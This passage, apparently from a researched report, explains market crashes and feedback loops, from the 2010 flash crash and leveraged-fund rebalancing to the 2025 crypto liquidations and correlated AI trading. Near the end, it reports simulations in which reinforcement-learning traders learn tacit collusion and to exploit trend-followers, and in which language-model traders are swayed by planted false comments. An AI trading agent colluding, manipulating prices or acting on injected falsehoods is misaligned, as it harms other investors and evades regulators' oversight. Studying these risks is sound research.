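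The earlier divergence is more relevant to the cause, although it could be a symptom. When prices move very quickly, quotes on different exchanges will drift apart simply because some update later than others. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016) covered a paper in which Eric Aldrich, Gregory Laughlin and Joseph Grundfest found anomalies in market data feeds at about the times when the crash began and ended. They could not tell whether the rapid trading had caused the anomalies or the anomalies had led traders to withdraw. Faulty feeds would give arbitrageurs a good reason to stop, since they could no longer be sure that a price difference was real. Menkveld and Yueshen called their own evidence "suggestive" in the published paper, *A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019).

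Better links between markets might not have prevented the damage, because arbitrage, while it was working, carried the selling from futures into shares. Kyle and Obizhaeva found that prices fell less in the crash of 1929 than their theory predicted, and took this as a sign that less integrated markets withstand market-wide selling better. A link lets a seller reach more buyers, but this helps only if those buyers are not already overwhelmed.

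### One-sided orders and the Sarao case

Another explanation starts hours before the fund's order. In *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (2011), David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued that orders had become "toxic", meaning that market makers were likely to lose money on whatever they bought and so would eventually leave.

To measure the toxicity of order flow, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara divided trading into blocks of equal volume and estimated how much of each block came from eager buyers and how much from eager sellers. In a block of 1,000 contracts with 700 eager sales and 300 eager purchases, the imbalance is 400, or 40 per cent. Their measure, VPIN, is the average imbalance over recent blocks. They reported that VPIN was exceptionally high in the hours before the crash and proposed it as an early warning.

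Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). In their calculations, the measure reached its record after the crash, not before it. They also found that it generally predicted price swings poorly, and that most of its apparent success came from a mechanical link with trading intensity. Because the measure rises when trading is busy, a high reading may be weak evidence that orders are one-sided.

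This is a serious objection to using VPIN as a warning signal, but it doesn't refute the underlying idea. Selling was clearly one-sided during the crash, given the surplus of 33,944 contracts, and market makers do lose money when they buy into such a fall. It remains doubtful whether anyone could have measured the danger an hour earlier.

In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London-based trader, with manipulating the E-mini market by spoofing, which means posting orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone accepts them. Large offers to sell make other traders expect the price to fall, so they lower their own prices. According to the CFTC, Sarao's program kept several large sell orders slightly above the current price and moved them as it changed. On 6 May 2010 it did this for over two hours, with orders worth close to $200 million. Sarao pleaded guilty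 to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

He pleaded guilty to spoofing the market, but that does not establish that he caused the crash. At about $55,000 a contract, his $200 million in orders came to roughly 3,600 contracts, compared with the fund's 75,000, and he did not intend them to trade. He had used similar methods on many other days without a crash, and he had switched the program off by about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. The CFTC claimed only that he contributed to an imbalance in the order book, which was one of the conditions for the crash. That is plausible, since other programs used data from the order book and may have responded to his orders as if they were real. It is unknown how many buyers his orders drove away.

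### When fast traders absorb a fall

High-frequency traders do not always leave the market during sharp falls, so the events of 6 May need further explanation. In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (2018), Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues studied very large, sudden price changes using data in which Nasdaq had identified the high-frequency firms. On average, these firms traded against the movement and absorbed some of the imbalance that other traders had created. The researchers found little evidence that high-frequency firms caused such movements.

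When several shares moved sharply at the same time, however, high-frequency firms took more liquidity than they supplied, probably because a firm's limits apply to its total risk. A firm can buy 1,000 shares in one falling company with little added risk, but buying 1,000 shares in each of 200 falling companies is a large bet on the whole market. In the flash crash many shares fell together, so the record of fast traders in single shares had been falsely reassuring.

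How quickly a crisis unfolds also seems to affect whether fast traders keep supplying liquidity. *Data-driven measures of high-frequency trading* (2024) estimated how much liquidity they supplied and took during the Covid-19 panic of March 2020, which lasted weeks rather than minutes. At the peak of the crisis, the estimated amount they supplied rose by about 13 per cent and the amount they took by about 5 per cent. Firms had time to adjust their holdings and find more capital. Even so, the gap between the best buying and selling prices roughly tripled, so the extra supply was small compared with the need.

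### Where the disagreement lies

Few researchers now dispute that the market was already short of buyers when the large order arrived, or that automated trading amplified the fall. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research, says that high-frequency traders amplified the crash but did not trigger it.

The role of the fund's order is more disputed. In the Los Angeles Times (2010), the finance professor James Angel called the crash "a case of sloppy order execution". The company had earlier carried out a similar order more slowly without causing a crash, which supports his view. But the 75,000 contracts in the May order made up only 1.5 per cent of the day's volume, and prices recovered while the fund was still selling. This crash probably would not have happened without the order, but the same order would probably have done far less damage on a calmer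 day.

The other accounts mostly give different reasons why the buyers left, but these reasons are compatible. Traders may have reached their limits, lost confidence in their data, reacted to false orders and found arbitrage too risky, all within the same fifteen minutes. To judge how much each contributed, researchers would need a record of every order in futures and shares, including cancelled ones, with the account behind each order and times from clocks synchronized to a fraction of a second. Kirilenko and colleagues had the accounts but not the cancelled orders, and they covered only one market. Menkveld and Yueshen compared several markets, but they had only the large seller's records and had to infer what other traders were doing from prices.

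## Rules that force selling into a falling market

Forced selling happens when a rule or contract requires an owner to sell once a price or loss passes a set level. The owner has no choice, unlike the buyers who left the market in May 2010. For example, a lender may have the right to sell a borrower's shares if they fall by 20 per cent, even if the borrower thinks they are a bargain.

One forced sale does little harm in a busy market, but many owners may have thresholds at nearby prices. When the price falls to the highest threshold, a rule forces that owner to sell, and the sale pushes the price down to the next threshold.

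This mechanism is older than AI and needs little computing power. In the 1980s, large US investors adopted portfolio insurance, a strategy that limited losses by selling index futures as share prices fell, and selling more the further they fell. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average dropped by nearly 23 per cent while portfolio insurers were selling heavily. Economists still dispute how much of the fall this selling caused. In February 2018, volatility jumped suddenly while investment funds were following rules of this kind. Central Bank News (2018) reported that the jump reminded Claudio Borio, of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, of 1987.

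### Why opposite bets lead to the same trade

A leveraged fund promises investors a fixed multiple of an asset's return each day, and an inverse fund promises the opposite of the asset's return, sometimes multiplied. Both kinds of fund must trade daily to keep these promises. AMRO, an economic research body for East and Southeast Asia, gives the example of a fund that promises double the return and has $100 of investors' money. It needs a position that gains or loses as much as $200 of the asset would. If the asset rises by 1 per cent, the fund has $102 and needs a position of $204, but its existing position has grown only to $202, so it buys another $2. If the asset instead falls by 1 per cent, the fund sells $2.

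An inverse fund adds to this effect because it trades in the same direction. Suppose one has $100 and has sold $100 of borrowed shares, which it must eventually buy back. If the price rises by 10 per cent, the fund loses $10, leaving it with $90, and the shares it owes now cost $110. To match its bet to its assets again, it must buy $20 of shares.

Zhao (2026), in *Preying on Leveraged ETFs*, derives the size of the trade for any such fund. Call the fund's assets *A* and its promised multiple *L*, which is negative for an inverse fund. It starts the day with a position of *LA*. After a return of *r*, its assets are *A*(1 + *Lr*), so it needs a position of *LA*(1 + *Lr*), but it has one of *LA*(1 + *r*). The difference is what it must trade:

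L(L − 1) × A × r

A positive result means buying and a negative one means selling. Because *L*(*L* − 1) is positive for every multiple above 1 or below 0, the funds always buy after a rise and sell after a fall. *L*(*L* − 1) is 2 for a fund that doubles the return (*L* = 2) and for a plain inverse fund (*L* = −1), and 6 for a fund that targets twice the opposite of the return (*L* = −2). Oakland (2023), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, adds that the funds must trade towards the end of the day, which leaves little time to find someone to take the other side.

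In an invented example, an inverse fund with *L* = −1 and $2 billion in assets must buy $0.4 billion (2 × $2 billion × 10 per cent) after a 10 per cent rise. If every $0.1 billion of buying raises the price by 2 per cent, this purchase adds 8 per cent, so the loop gain is 0.8. The next purchase adds 6.4 per cent, and the total rise approaches 50 per cent. If liquidity halves, each $0.1 billion raises the price by 4 per cent and the gain is 1.6.

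| Trips round the loop | Total rise at a gain of 0.8 | Total rise at a gain of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 26% |
| 2 | 24% | 52% |
| 3 | 30% | 93% |
| 4 | 34% | Fund has nothing left |

The fund loses everything once the price doubles. The loop ends there because the fund has closed its whole position. Even at a gain of 0.8, the fund would lose half its assets on a day when outside news justified a loss of only a tenth.

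### The volatility funds of 5 February 2018

The VIX is an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing over the coming month, calculated from option prices. It usually rises when shares fall. Traders can't buy the index itself, but they can trade futures based on it. By 2017, several funds offered leveraged or inverse bets on those futures, and four of the main ones together had about $4 billion.

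According to BIS's *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), the VIX had been rising since the previous trading day, so everyone in the market could tell that both types of fund would have to buy futures before they published their values at 4:15 p.m. From about 3:30, other traders appear to have started buying ahead of them. This raised the price, which increased the amount the funds had to buy. In the minute at 4:08, traders traded 115,862 contracts, about a quarter of the entire market. One inverse product, XIV, lost 84 per cent of its value, and its issuer closed it. The VIX rose 20 points that day, its largest daily increase since the 1987 crash.

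BIS economists estimated that expectations of future volatility had risen far less than the VIX, which suggests that trading pressure caused much of the jump. They did not estimate the loop gain, and their trading data do not show how many of the contracts traded at 4:08 were bought by the funds. But the funds' published rules clearly required them to buy more futures as the price rose. If the funds had fixed the size of their orders using the 3:30 price, traders who bought ahead of them could still have raised the price of the futures, but not the number the funds had to buy.

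The disturbance also reached the stock market. Dealers who sold VIX futures to the funds protected themselves by selling E-mini futures, and peaks and troughs in the VIX futures came slightly before those in the E-mini. Lower share prices tend to raise the VIX, so this selling may have formed a second, wider loop. But the loop cannot explain most of that day's 4 per cent fall in shares, because the stock market closed at 4 p.m., before the funds' heaviest buying.

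### When traders know that an order is coming

Predictable orders can be harmless, because sellers who know that a fund must buy at the close can plan to meet the demand. Several US studies found that the daily trades of leveraged funds had only modest effects. Zhao argues that predictable orders become a problem when the funds are large compared with the market they trade in. Speculators can then profit without manipulation or collusion by buying early in the day and selling to the fund at the close. Their early buying raises the price, which increases the amount the fund must buy.

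Zhao's evidence comes from South Korea, where sixteen funds tied to either Samsung Electronics or the chipmaker SK Hynix started trading on 27 May 2026. Over the next three months, falls in the main share index halted the whole market seven times, more than in the previous 26 years. Orders required by the funds' rules averaged 22 per cent of daily trading in SK Hynix and reached 50 per cent on the peak day. AMRO estimates that such trades in the United States total about $50 billion a day, equivalent to only 1.6 per cent of trading in S&P 500 futures.

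After the launch, about three quarters of the two shares' first response to overnight US news reversed by the next day's close. Zhao found no such reversal in other Korean shares, or in the same two shares before the funds existed, which is good evidence that the funds distorted closing prices. The size of the effect is less certain, because Zhao's estimate that SK Hynix's annualised volatility would have been 100 per cent without the funds, rather than 137 per cent, relies on a model of how speculators behave.

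AMRO suggests spreading the funds' orders over a longer period, but in Zhao's simulations this made volatility worse, because traders who have seen the morning's news can predict the orders whenever the funds place them. Checking each share separately can also miss distortions caused by funds tied to other shares. Woo (2026), in *The Loop-Gain Matrix*, estimated that the loop gain from the funds tied to Samsung was a moderate 0.24, but that about 41 per cent of the variation in distortions to Samsung's closing price came from the funds tied to SK Hynix.

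Thresholds can also move during a crash. Silver fell by about 30 per cent in one day in late January 2026, after rising by more than 50 per cent earlier that month. BIS's *Boom and bust of the recent silver and gold rush* (2026) describes leveraged funds selling as the price dropped while several exchanges raised the deposits that futures traders had to hold. A trader whose deposit had been large enough in the morning could be forced to sell even if the price fell no further.

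### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

At 4:50 p.m. Eastern time (20:50 UTC) on Friday 10 October 2025, Donald Trump announced a further 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Traditional markets were closed, as White, in *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*, points out, but crypto exchanges trade around the clock. Within a few hours they had forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts, according to Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*

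Most of these positions were perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. Traders need to put up only a small part of a position's value as collateral. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) describes a trader who puts up $1,000 for a $10,000 position. A 10 per cent fall would use up the $1,000, so the exchange automatically closes, or liquidates, the position after a fall of about 9 per cent. If the price drops too fast and the exchange can sell only at 12 per cent below the starting price, the loss is $1,200 and somebody else has to cover the remaining $200.

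*Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries* (Garcia Ocampo, Goodrich and Lovicu, 2026) calls the $19 billion "direct losses". The figure is more likely the total size of the liquidated positions. Traders' own losses were probably much smaller, since Chitra's trader has only a tenth of the position's value at stake. But the total is a lower bound, because some exchanges report only one or two liquidations a second.

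An exchange can close the positions of profitable traders when liquidations leave a shortfall that its reserves can't cover, which is called auto-deleveraging. Every perpetual future has a trader on each side, so the exchange can cancel a failed bet on a rise against a successful bet on a fall. Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes all its trades, closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that the exchange took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more profit from the winners than it needed to cover the shortfall.

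Auto-deleveraging is unfair to the winners, but it weakens the feedback loop because no sale has to go through the order book. It may also move the selling elsewhere. A trader who held the winning position as a hedge for coins on another exchange suddenly loses that hedge and may decide to sell the coins.

In *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026), Garcia Seuma also used Hyperliquid's records to estimate the loop gain during the crash, multiplying the price movement per dollar of forced selling by the amount of forced selling that each further fall set off. The gain was about 0.03 on the previous day and about 0.2 in the half-hour after the announcement. A gain of 0.2 makes a fall only a quarter larger. One reason the gain stayed so low is that a backstop run by the exchange absorbed about 63 per cent of the forced sales directly. In the worst minute, forced sales came to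 $641 million, but only $64 million reached the order book.

These figures suggest that the tariff news and a shortage of buyers did more damage on Hyperliquid than its internal loop. They are much weaker evidence about the crypto market as a whole, because a forced sale on Hyperliquid can lower prices on other exchanges and set off liquidations there, which then lower the price on Hyperliquid again. Measuring one exchange misses most of this feedback. The estimates are also averages over periods in which conditions changed from minute to minute. Garcia Seuma acknowledges both limits and predicts that exchanges without a similar backstop had a higher gain, but that prediction has not been tested.

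### Price feeds that followed the local market

An exchange must price a trader's collateral to decide whether to liquidate a position. On Binance, the largest crypto exchange, many traders had put up USDe as collateral, a token designed to stay at one dollar. The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* reports that Binance valued USDe at the price on its own exchange instead of the price on larger markets. USDe briefly fell to 65 cents on Binance while barely moving on other platforms. Traders who had put it up appeared to have too little collateral, so Binance liquidated their positions. Any sale of their USDe to cover the debts would have pushed its price there down again.

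Binance's systems had also partly failed under the load. Garcia Ocampo and colleagues write that this stopped investors from closing positions and opened gaps between Binance's prices and those elsewhere. They cite reports that customers lost $600 million through liquidations linked to USDe and two other tokens. Binance paid $283 million in compensation. Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025) reports that it later offered another $300 million to users with forced liquidations.

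The local feed probably did not start the wider crash. Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* puts the market's low at 21:20 to 21:21 UTC and the severe falls in the three tokens after 21:36. Binance has an interest in this account, but Hyperliquid's data support the timing of the market's low. Forced sales there peaked at 21:19, and *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) found waves of auto-deleveraging between 21:16 and 21:21.

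In *Synthetic Stablecoins and Financial Stability* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), economists at the New York Fed argue that investors cashing in the stablecoin USDe forced its issuer to sell ether, the cryptocurrency that backed it, which deepened ether's fall. A reader commented under the article that the issuer had over $9 billion in other stablecoins available for repayments and so did not need to sell. Minute-by-minute records of the issuer's ether sales would settle the disagreement.

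Valuing collateral at a fixed price would stop falling prices from forcing more sales, but it can leave lenders with losses. *When the Peg Breaks* (2026) compares two cases in crypto lending. When the stablecoin USDC fell to about 88 cents in March 2023, the lending service Aave valued it at the market price. Borrowers lost their collateral at depressed prices, but unpaid debts came to only about $300,000. When another token, USR, collapsed in March 2026, lending services still valued it at a dollar. No borrower faced liquidation, and lenders lost $8.55 million.

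### How borrowing spreads a crash

Forced selling can also spread a crash to assets unrelated to its cause. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own money and $40 million of borrowed money, invested equally in five stocks, and its lender allows it to hold no more than five times its own money. One stock falls by 20 per cent. The fund loses $2 million, so it has $8 million of its own and may hold only $40 million of stock, but it still has $48 million. It must sell $8 million. If it sells the same proportion of each holding, about $6.7 million of the sales will be in the four stocks that had not fallen. Those sales push down the four stocks' prices, so other funds that own them lose money and may have to sell too.

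Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018), in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, simulated this process. In their model, a network of funds borrowed to buy overlapping sets of assets, and each asset had a detailed order book in which simulated trading programs posted and cancelled offers. Earlier models of this kind had mostly assumed that a sale of a given size always moves the price by the same proportion. In this one, a price fall could make the next sale more damaging, as in May 2010.

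Under some conditions, the funds' borrowing limits alone spread a flash crash from one asset to others and bankrupted funds. The outcome depended heavily on how the trading programs behaved, how strictly the funds kept to their limits and which assets they shared. More similar portfolios sometimes made the system more stable, which surprised the researchers. When portfolios overlapped heavily, holding more kinds of asset had no consistent effect on how fast the crash spread.

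These results come from a simulated market, so they show that the mechanism can work but not how often it does. Paulin and colleagues left out links through index futures and trading across several exchanges, both of which could spread a crash further. They also gave every asset the same liquidity. In this simplified market, distress spread so quickly that precautions taken before a crash looked more effective than intervention after it began.

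## When many systems give the same answer at once

In a correlated response, many systems do the same thing at once because they share a model, data or a rule. For example, funds with similar borrowing limits sell at the same time because their lenders' rules require it. Programs can also act together because they run the same model or read the same news. Each system may be working properly, unlike the computers that crashed after the CrowdStrike update.

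Systems can give the same answer without affecting one another. If a thousand weather apps use the same mistaken forecast of rain, thousands of people may carry umbrellas on a dry day without any effect on the weather.

### Why adding more programs does not help

Markets depend on disagreement. If one program wrongly judges a share to be overpriced and sells, and another makes the opposite mistake and buys, their errors cancel. The more closely programs' decisions are correlated across a market, the less their errors cancel.

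Suppose *N* programs each decide how many shares to buy, with a negative number meaning a sale. Each decision has variance σ², and any two decisions have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the total has two parts: *N*σ² from the individual decisions, and *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ² from the tendency of each pair to move together. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average decision:

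σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Adding programs shrinks (1 − ρ)/*N* towards zero but leaves ρ unchanged. The table shows the variance of the average as a percentage of the variance of a single decision.

| Number of programs | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 10.9% | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 10.0% | 50.0% |

Suppose 10,000 programs each typically buy or sell about 100 shares (one standard deviation). If their decisions are unrelated, their combined order is typically about 10,000 shares in one direction or the other. If the correlation between each pair of programs is 0.5, the combined order is typically about 707,000 shares. The average of the decisions then varies about as much as the average of two independent ones, because the effective number of independent decisions cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

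### How correlation becomes feedback

A correlated response becomes feedback only when the systems' combined action changes the signal they all read. Suppose 100 programs read the same news report and each sells 100 shares. If buyers want 500 shares at each one-cent step, the price falls by 20 cents. The report has not changed, so these programs do not sell again. But if other programs sell 300 shares for every one-cent fall, each one-cent fall causes a further fall of 0.6 cents (a loop gain of 0.6), and the total fall is 50 cents.

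Doubling the number of programs that read the news doubles the initial fall to 40 cents and the total fall to $1. Doubling the number that watch the price raises the gain to 1.2, and the price keeps falling until something stops it. Similar reactions to prices are therefore more dangerous than similar reactions to outside news, even when the same number of shares is involved at first.

Correlation can also steady a market. If every program detects that a share has become too cheap, they all buy it and the price recovers sooner.

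### A false tweet and a crowded trade

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 1 per cent within minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in market value. Prices recovered a few minutes later, once the agency and the White House had denied the story.

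Some trading firms already had programs that scanned headlines and social media for words such as "explosion" and traded on them. The tweet gave many of these programs the same bad input at once. Sales based on the tweet were correlated but involved no feedback, because selling could not change the tweet. Other traders saw only the falling price, and any who sold because of it created a feedback loop, since their sales could push the price down further. It is unclear how much of the selling came from each group, or from people who read the tweet themselves.

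The recovery was probably quick in large part because anyone could easily check the story, whereas in May 2010 there was no false report to deny.

Losses among quantitative funds in August 2007 came closer to pure feedback. These funds chose shares by statistical methods, and many had arrived at similar portfolios, so a large sale by one could reduce the value of the others' holdings. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) cites research showing that one or more large portfolios had to be sold quickly, and that falling prices then spread the losses to funds with no formal connection to the sellers.

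### What happened when ChatGPT stopped working

Real market data on the effect of language models are scarce. The most direct evidence comes from *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026), which uses 21 unexpected ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. If small investors trade more alike because they consult the same chatbot, they should trade less alike when it is unavailable. The study covered 2,340 stocks and compared five-minute periods during each outage with the same times of day over the previous five trading days.

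Small investors made 6.3 per cent fewer trades during the outages, which suggests some of them were using ChatGPT to trade. Stocks also moved together less. The pattern that best described the market's movements accounted for 11.4 per cent of the variation in returns during outages and 17.0 per cent at other times. Volatility fell by 9 per cent, and the part of it common to the whole market fell by 27.5 per cent. When ChatGPT was available, heavy selling by small investors tended to push prices down briefly before they rebounded, which suggests the investors had overreacted.

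These results fit the idea that people who share an adviser make the same mistakes rather than different ones. But a 27.5 per cent drop is surprisingly large when one group's trades fell by 6.3 per cent. Investors who kept trading may have acted more independently. With only 21 outages, there is also a real possibility that they happened to fall on calmer days. Xiaoxue He could not see individual accounts or what people asked ChatGPT. The study found more volatility but no crash, and the investors were people who could ignore the advice.

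### How alike language models are

Using models from several companies would help if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using existing answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, when choosing randomly among the three wrong options would produce 33 per cent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

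Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people choose them too. More worryingly, accurate models shared more of their errors than inaccurate models did, even when different companies had built them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while typical figures for human forecasters are 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, asking three models with a correlation of 0.77 is equivalent to getting about 1.2 independent opinions, and asking three people with a correlation of 0.2 is equivalent to getting about 2.1. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from other studies, so the gap could partly reflect harder questions.

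Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured trading decisions directly by giving seven language models 64 invented market situations. The situations varied in the share's true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and true value, leaving the part that does not help to correct the price. Averaging over any number of models could not reduce the variance of this remainder below 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model. That implies a correlation of nearly 0.5 between models, as in the last column of the table.

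More capable models were also more alike, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. The trend with capability is less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and one unusual model affects six pairs. But Kim and colleagues found the same tendency across hundreds of models in a different task, which makes the trend more credible.

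Similar judgements can lead many investors to buy the same shares. Institutional Investor reports that in research from the National Bureau of Economic Research, leading language models put an average of 41 per cent of their model portfolios into semiconductor stocks. The problem can also arise inside one firm. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a system in which 21 agents build portfolios by different methods, and warns that the apparent variety could amount to "a single hidden bet" if all the agents run on one language model.

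### Copying others and reading the same source

Economists often use "herding" more narrowly, for investors who ignore their own information and copy other people's trades. By this definition, language models may herd less than people do. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment that earlier researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. Each participant received a private signal about whether an asset's value was high or low, saw how others had traded, and then chose what to do.

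Four language models followed their private signals in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. Earlier trades led the professionals to disregard their signals in about 20 per cent of decisions, and the models in 0 to 9 per cent. When the models did this, they usually traded against the crowd. They relied too much on their own signals, since other people's trades can contain useful information. Given extra instructions on how to maximise profit, they followed the crowd when that was the best choice, though still not readily.

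However, the colours used as private signals also affected the models' decisions. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, very few of those decisions were rational.

Agents that show little herding in this sense can still respond strongly in the same direction. Participants in the experiment received separate signals, so their choices varied when each followed its own. If a million agents use the same model to read the same news story, they can all sell even though each follows only its own reading. Hansen and Lee set aside the risk of shared models as a separate question. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has yet tested whether agents copy one another more in a crisis.

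### False commentary in a simulated market

Ross and colleagues also put language models into a simulated market to see how the models' similar decisions would affect prices. The market had one stock, whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The language models traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. As the proportion of language models among the traders grew, the price stayed closer to the true value. The models' similarity did no harm here because they were all acting on correct information.

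The researchers then gave every model eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When language models made up the whole market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level with random traders alone. The false comments also reduced the share of the models' orders that moved the price towards the true value, from 100 per cent with neutral comments to 68 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

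This resembles the 2013 tweet, but without a denial. The comments never stopped, and no trader had independent information. The text also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so some of the effect may just be the models following instructions. The simulation is good evidence that correct information was keeping the models useful, but weaker evidence about how long a real falsehood would last. It also shows little about feedback, because the comments didn't change with the price.

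### A model of AI wealth managers

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market in which AI agents manage savings for ordinary clients. Each agent forms views on 20 large US stocks, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades. The simulation draws its underlying returns from 8,312 real trading days between 1990 and 2022, and the agents' own trades move prices further. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli used measurements by Ross and colleagues to set how similar their views are.

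The calculation shows how a huge number of clients can shrink to a handful of opinions. Kohli assumes that 40 per cent of the variation in the agents' views comes from clients' personal circumstances. Of the rest, 48 per cent is common to all language models and 52 per cent is specific to each provider. In September 2026 one provider accounted for 80.5 per cent of chatbot use, and at the measured market shares two randomly chosen clients have a 66 per cent chance of using the same provider. The correlation between their agents' views is therefore

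0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

and the views of any number of clients vary like those of about two independent investors. Even if clients were spread evenly over a very large number of providers, the figure would rise only to about 3.5.

This uniformity did not cause market-wide selling in the simulation. Kohli found that in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods, agents managing 5 per cent of the market pushed it down by about 1.4 per cent. This effect did not grow when more of them relied on the same model, and dividing clients equally among ten providers made no measurable difference. An agent that prefers one stock usually sells another to buy it, so even agents with identical views mostly move money around within the market.

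Most of the damage came from automatic risk rules. Half of the agents reduced their holdings when volatility passed a target, and 30 per cent halved them after a 15 per cent loss. These rules made many agents sell across their whole portfolios at the same time, whatever they thought of individual stocks. Agents that checked risk daily and traded immediately caused market falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by a conventional automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month. Giving the agents different settings for their risk rules cut the falls by about half.

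Kohli concludes that concentration on a few models leads instead to crowding, where many clients buy or sell the same stocks. The results support this only in part. Making views more personal reduced the distortions between stocks by 10 to 15 per cent, but spreading clients over ten equal providers barely changed them. Concentration clearly mattered when one provider's model went wrong. A falsely pessimistic signal sent to the provider with 80 per cent of the agents lowered the market by 1.05 per cent, compared with 0.19 per cent when the affected provider had 10 per cent.

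Shared views were harmless to the market as a whole because they were mostly about which stocks to prefer. But if a popular model's advice were to leave the stock market altogether, concentration would matter a great deal, as it did with the false signal.

The simulation contains little feedback. Kohli tried a harsher version in which every agent followed the risk rules and prices fell in proportion to sales. Even with agents managing a fifth of the market, the estimated loop gain was only 0.06, which would enlarge a shock by about 6 per cent. The agents did harm mainly by selling together, not by reacting to one another's sales. But the simulation advances one day at a time, so it cannot contain a loop that completes in seconds, like the one in May 2010. It also leaves out traders who would anticipate the agents' orders and could make the falls smaller or larger.

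In Kohli's replays of past crises, agents managing 10 per cent of the market deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points. In the slower crisis of 2008, they made the market's lowest point slightly less severe because they sold early and had begun to buy again before the market reached it.

### Speculators that learn to exploit trend-followers

AI traders might also learn to profit from other traders' reactions. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein have studied this with programs trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more. Each program keeps a table of the estimated profit from every action in every situation, and updates it after each trade.

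In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), AI trading programs learned to earn more than they could have under competition, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. Goldstein (2026) explained at a European Central Bank conference that this happened in two ways. When prices contained little random noise, the programs learned to trade cautiously and to respond aggressively if the price suggested that a rival had stopped doing so. When prices were noisy, they abandoned aggressive strategies too readily after bad luck and mistakenly settled on cautious ones. Both behaviors made the market less liquid, which strengthens any existing feedback loop but is not itself a collapse.

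A later study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), describes behavior closer to a crash. Dou enabled the programs to plan ahead and added trend-followers, investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. When trend-following was strong, the programs learned to buy together, let the trend-followers push the price higher, and then sell to them. They also learned to do the reverse with falling prices.

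Suppose two speculators have learned when they can set off feedback from trend-followers. They buy a share at around $10 and lift its price to $10.20. Trend-followers buy in response to the rise and push the price to $10.60. The speculators then sell at an average of $10.40, the price drops, and the trend-followers also sell, at a loss.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) notes that earlier economists had shown how rational human speculators can also amplify trend-following, and derives a similar result for learning agents. The simulations add evidence that programs can discover the strategy without instruction or agreement. This matters because, as Goldstein points out, investigators usually look for communication or shared intent to prove collusion. Other learning programs may behave differently. In related work summarised by Aldridge and Krawciw,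 programs with imprecise information sometimes failed to coordinate, and prices became steadier.

All of this happened in simulated markets. Goldstein cited the shortage of real trading data as a reason for using them. Programs in such experiments can practise against the same few rivals for as long as the researchers like, while a real speculator faces newcomers, changing rules and trend-followers who may also learn.

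The type of program also affects the outcome. A researcher interviewed by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) described a comparison between language models and investor programs trained by reinforcement learning. The trained programs tended to move together and often settled on a bad choice, such as all withdrawing early. The language models were more stable but harder to predict. *Machine Spirits* (2026) similarly concludes that markets with language-model traders can behave in so many ways that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form.

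### The Bank of England's warnings

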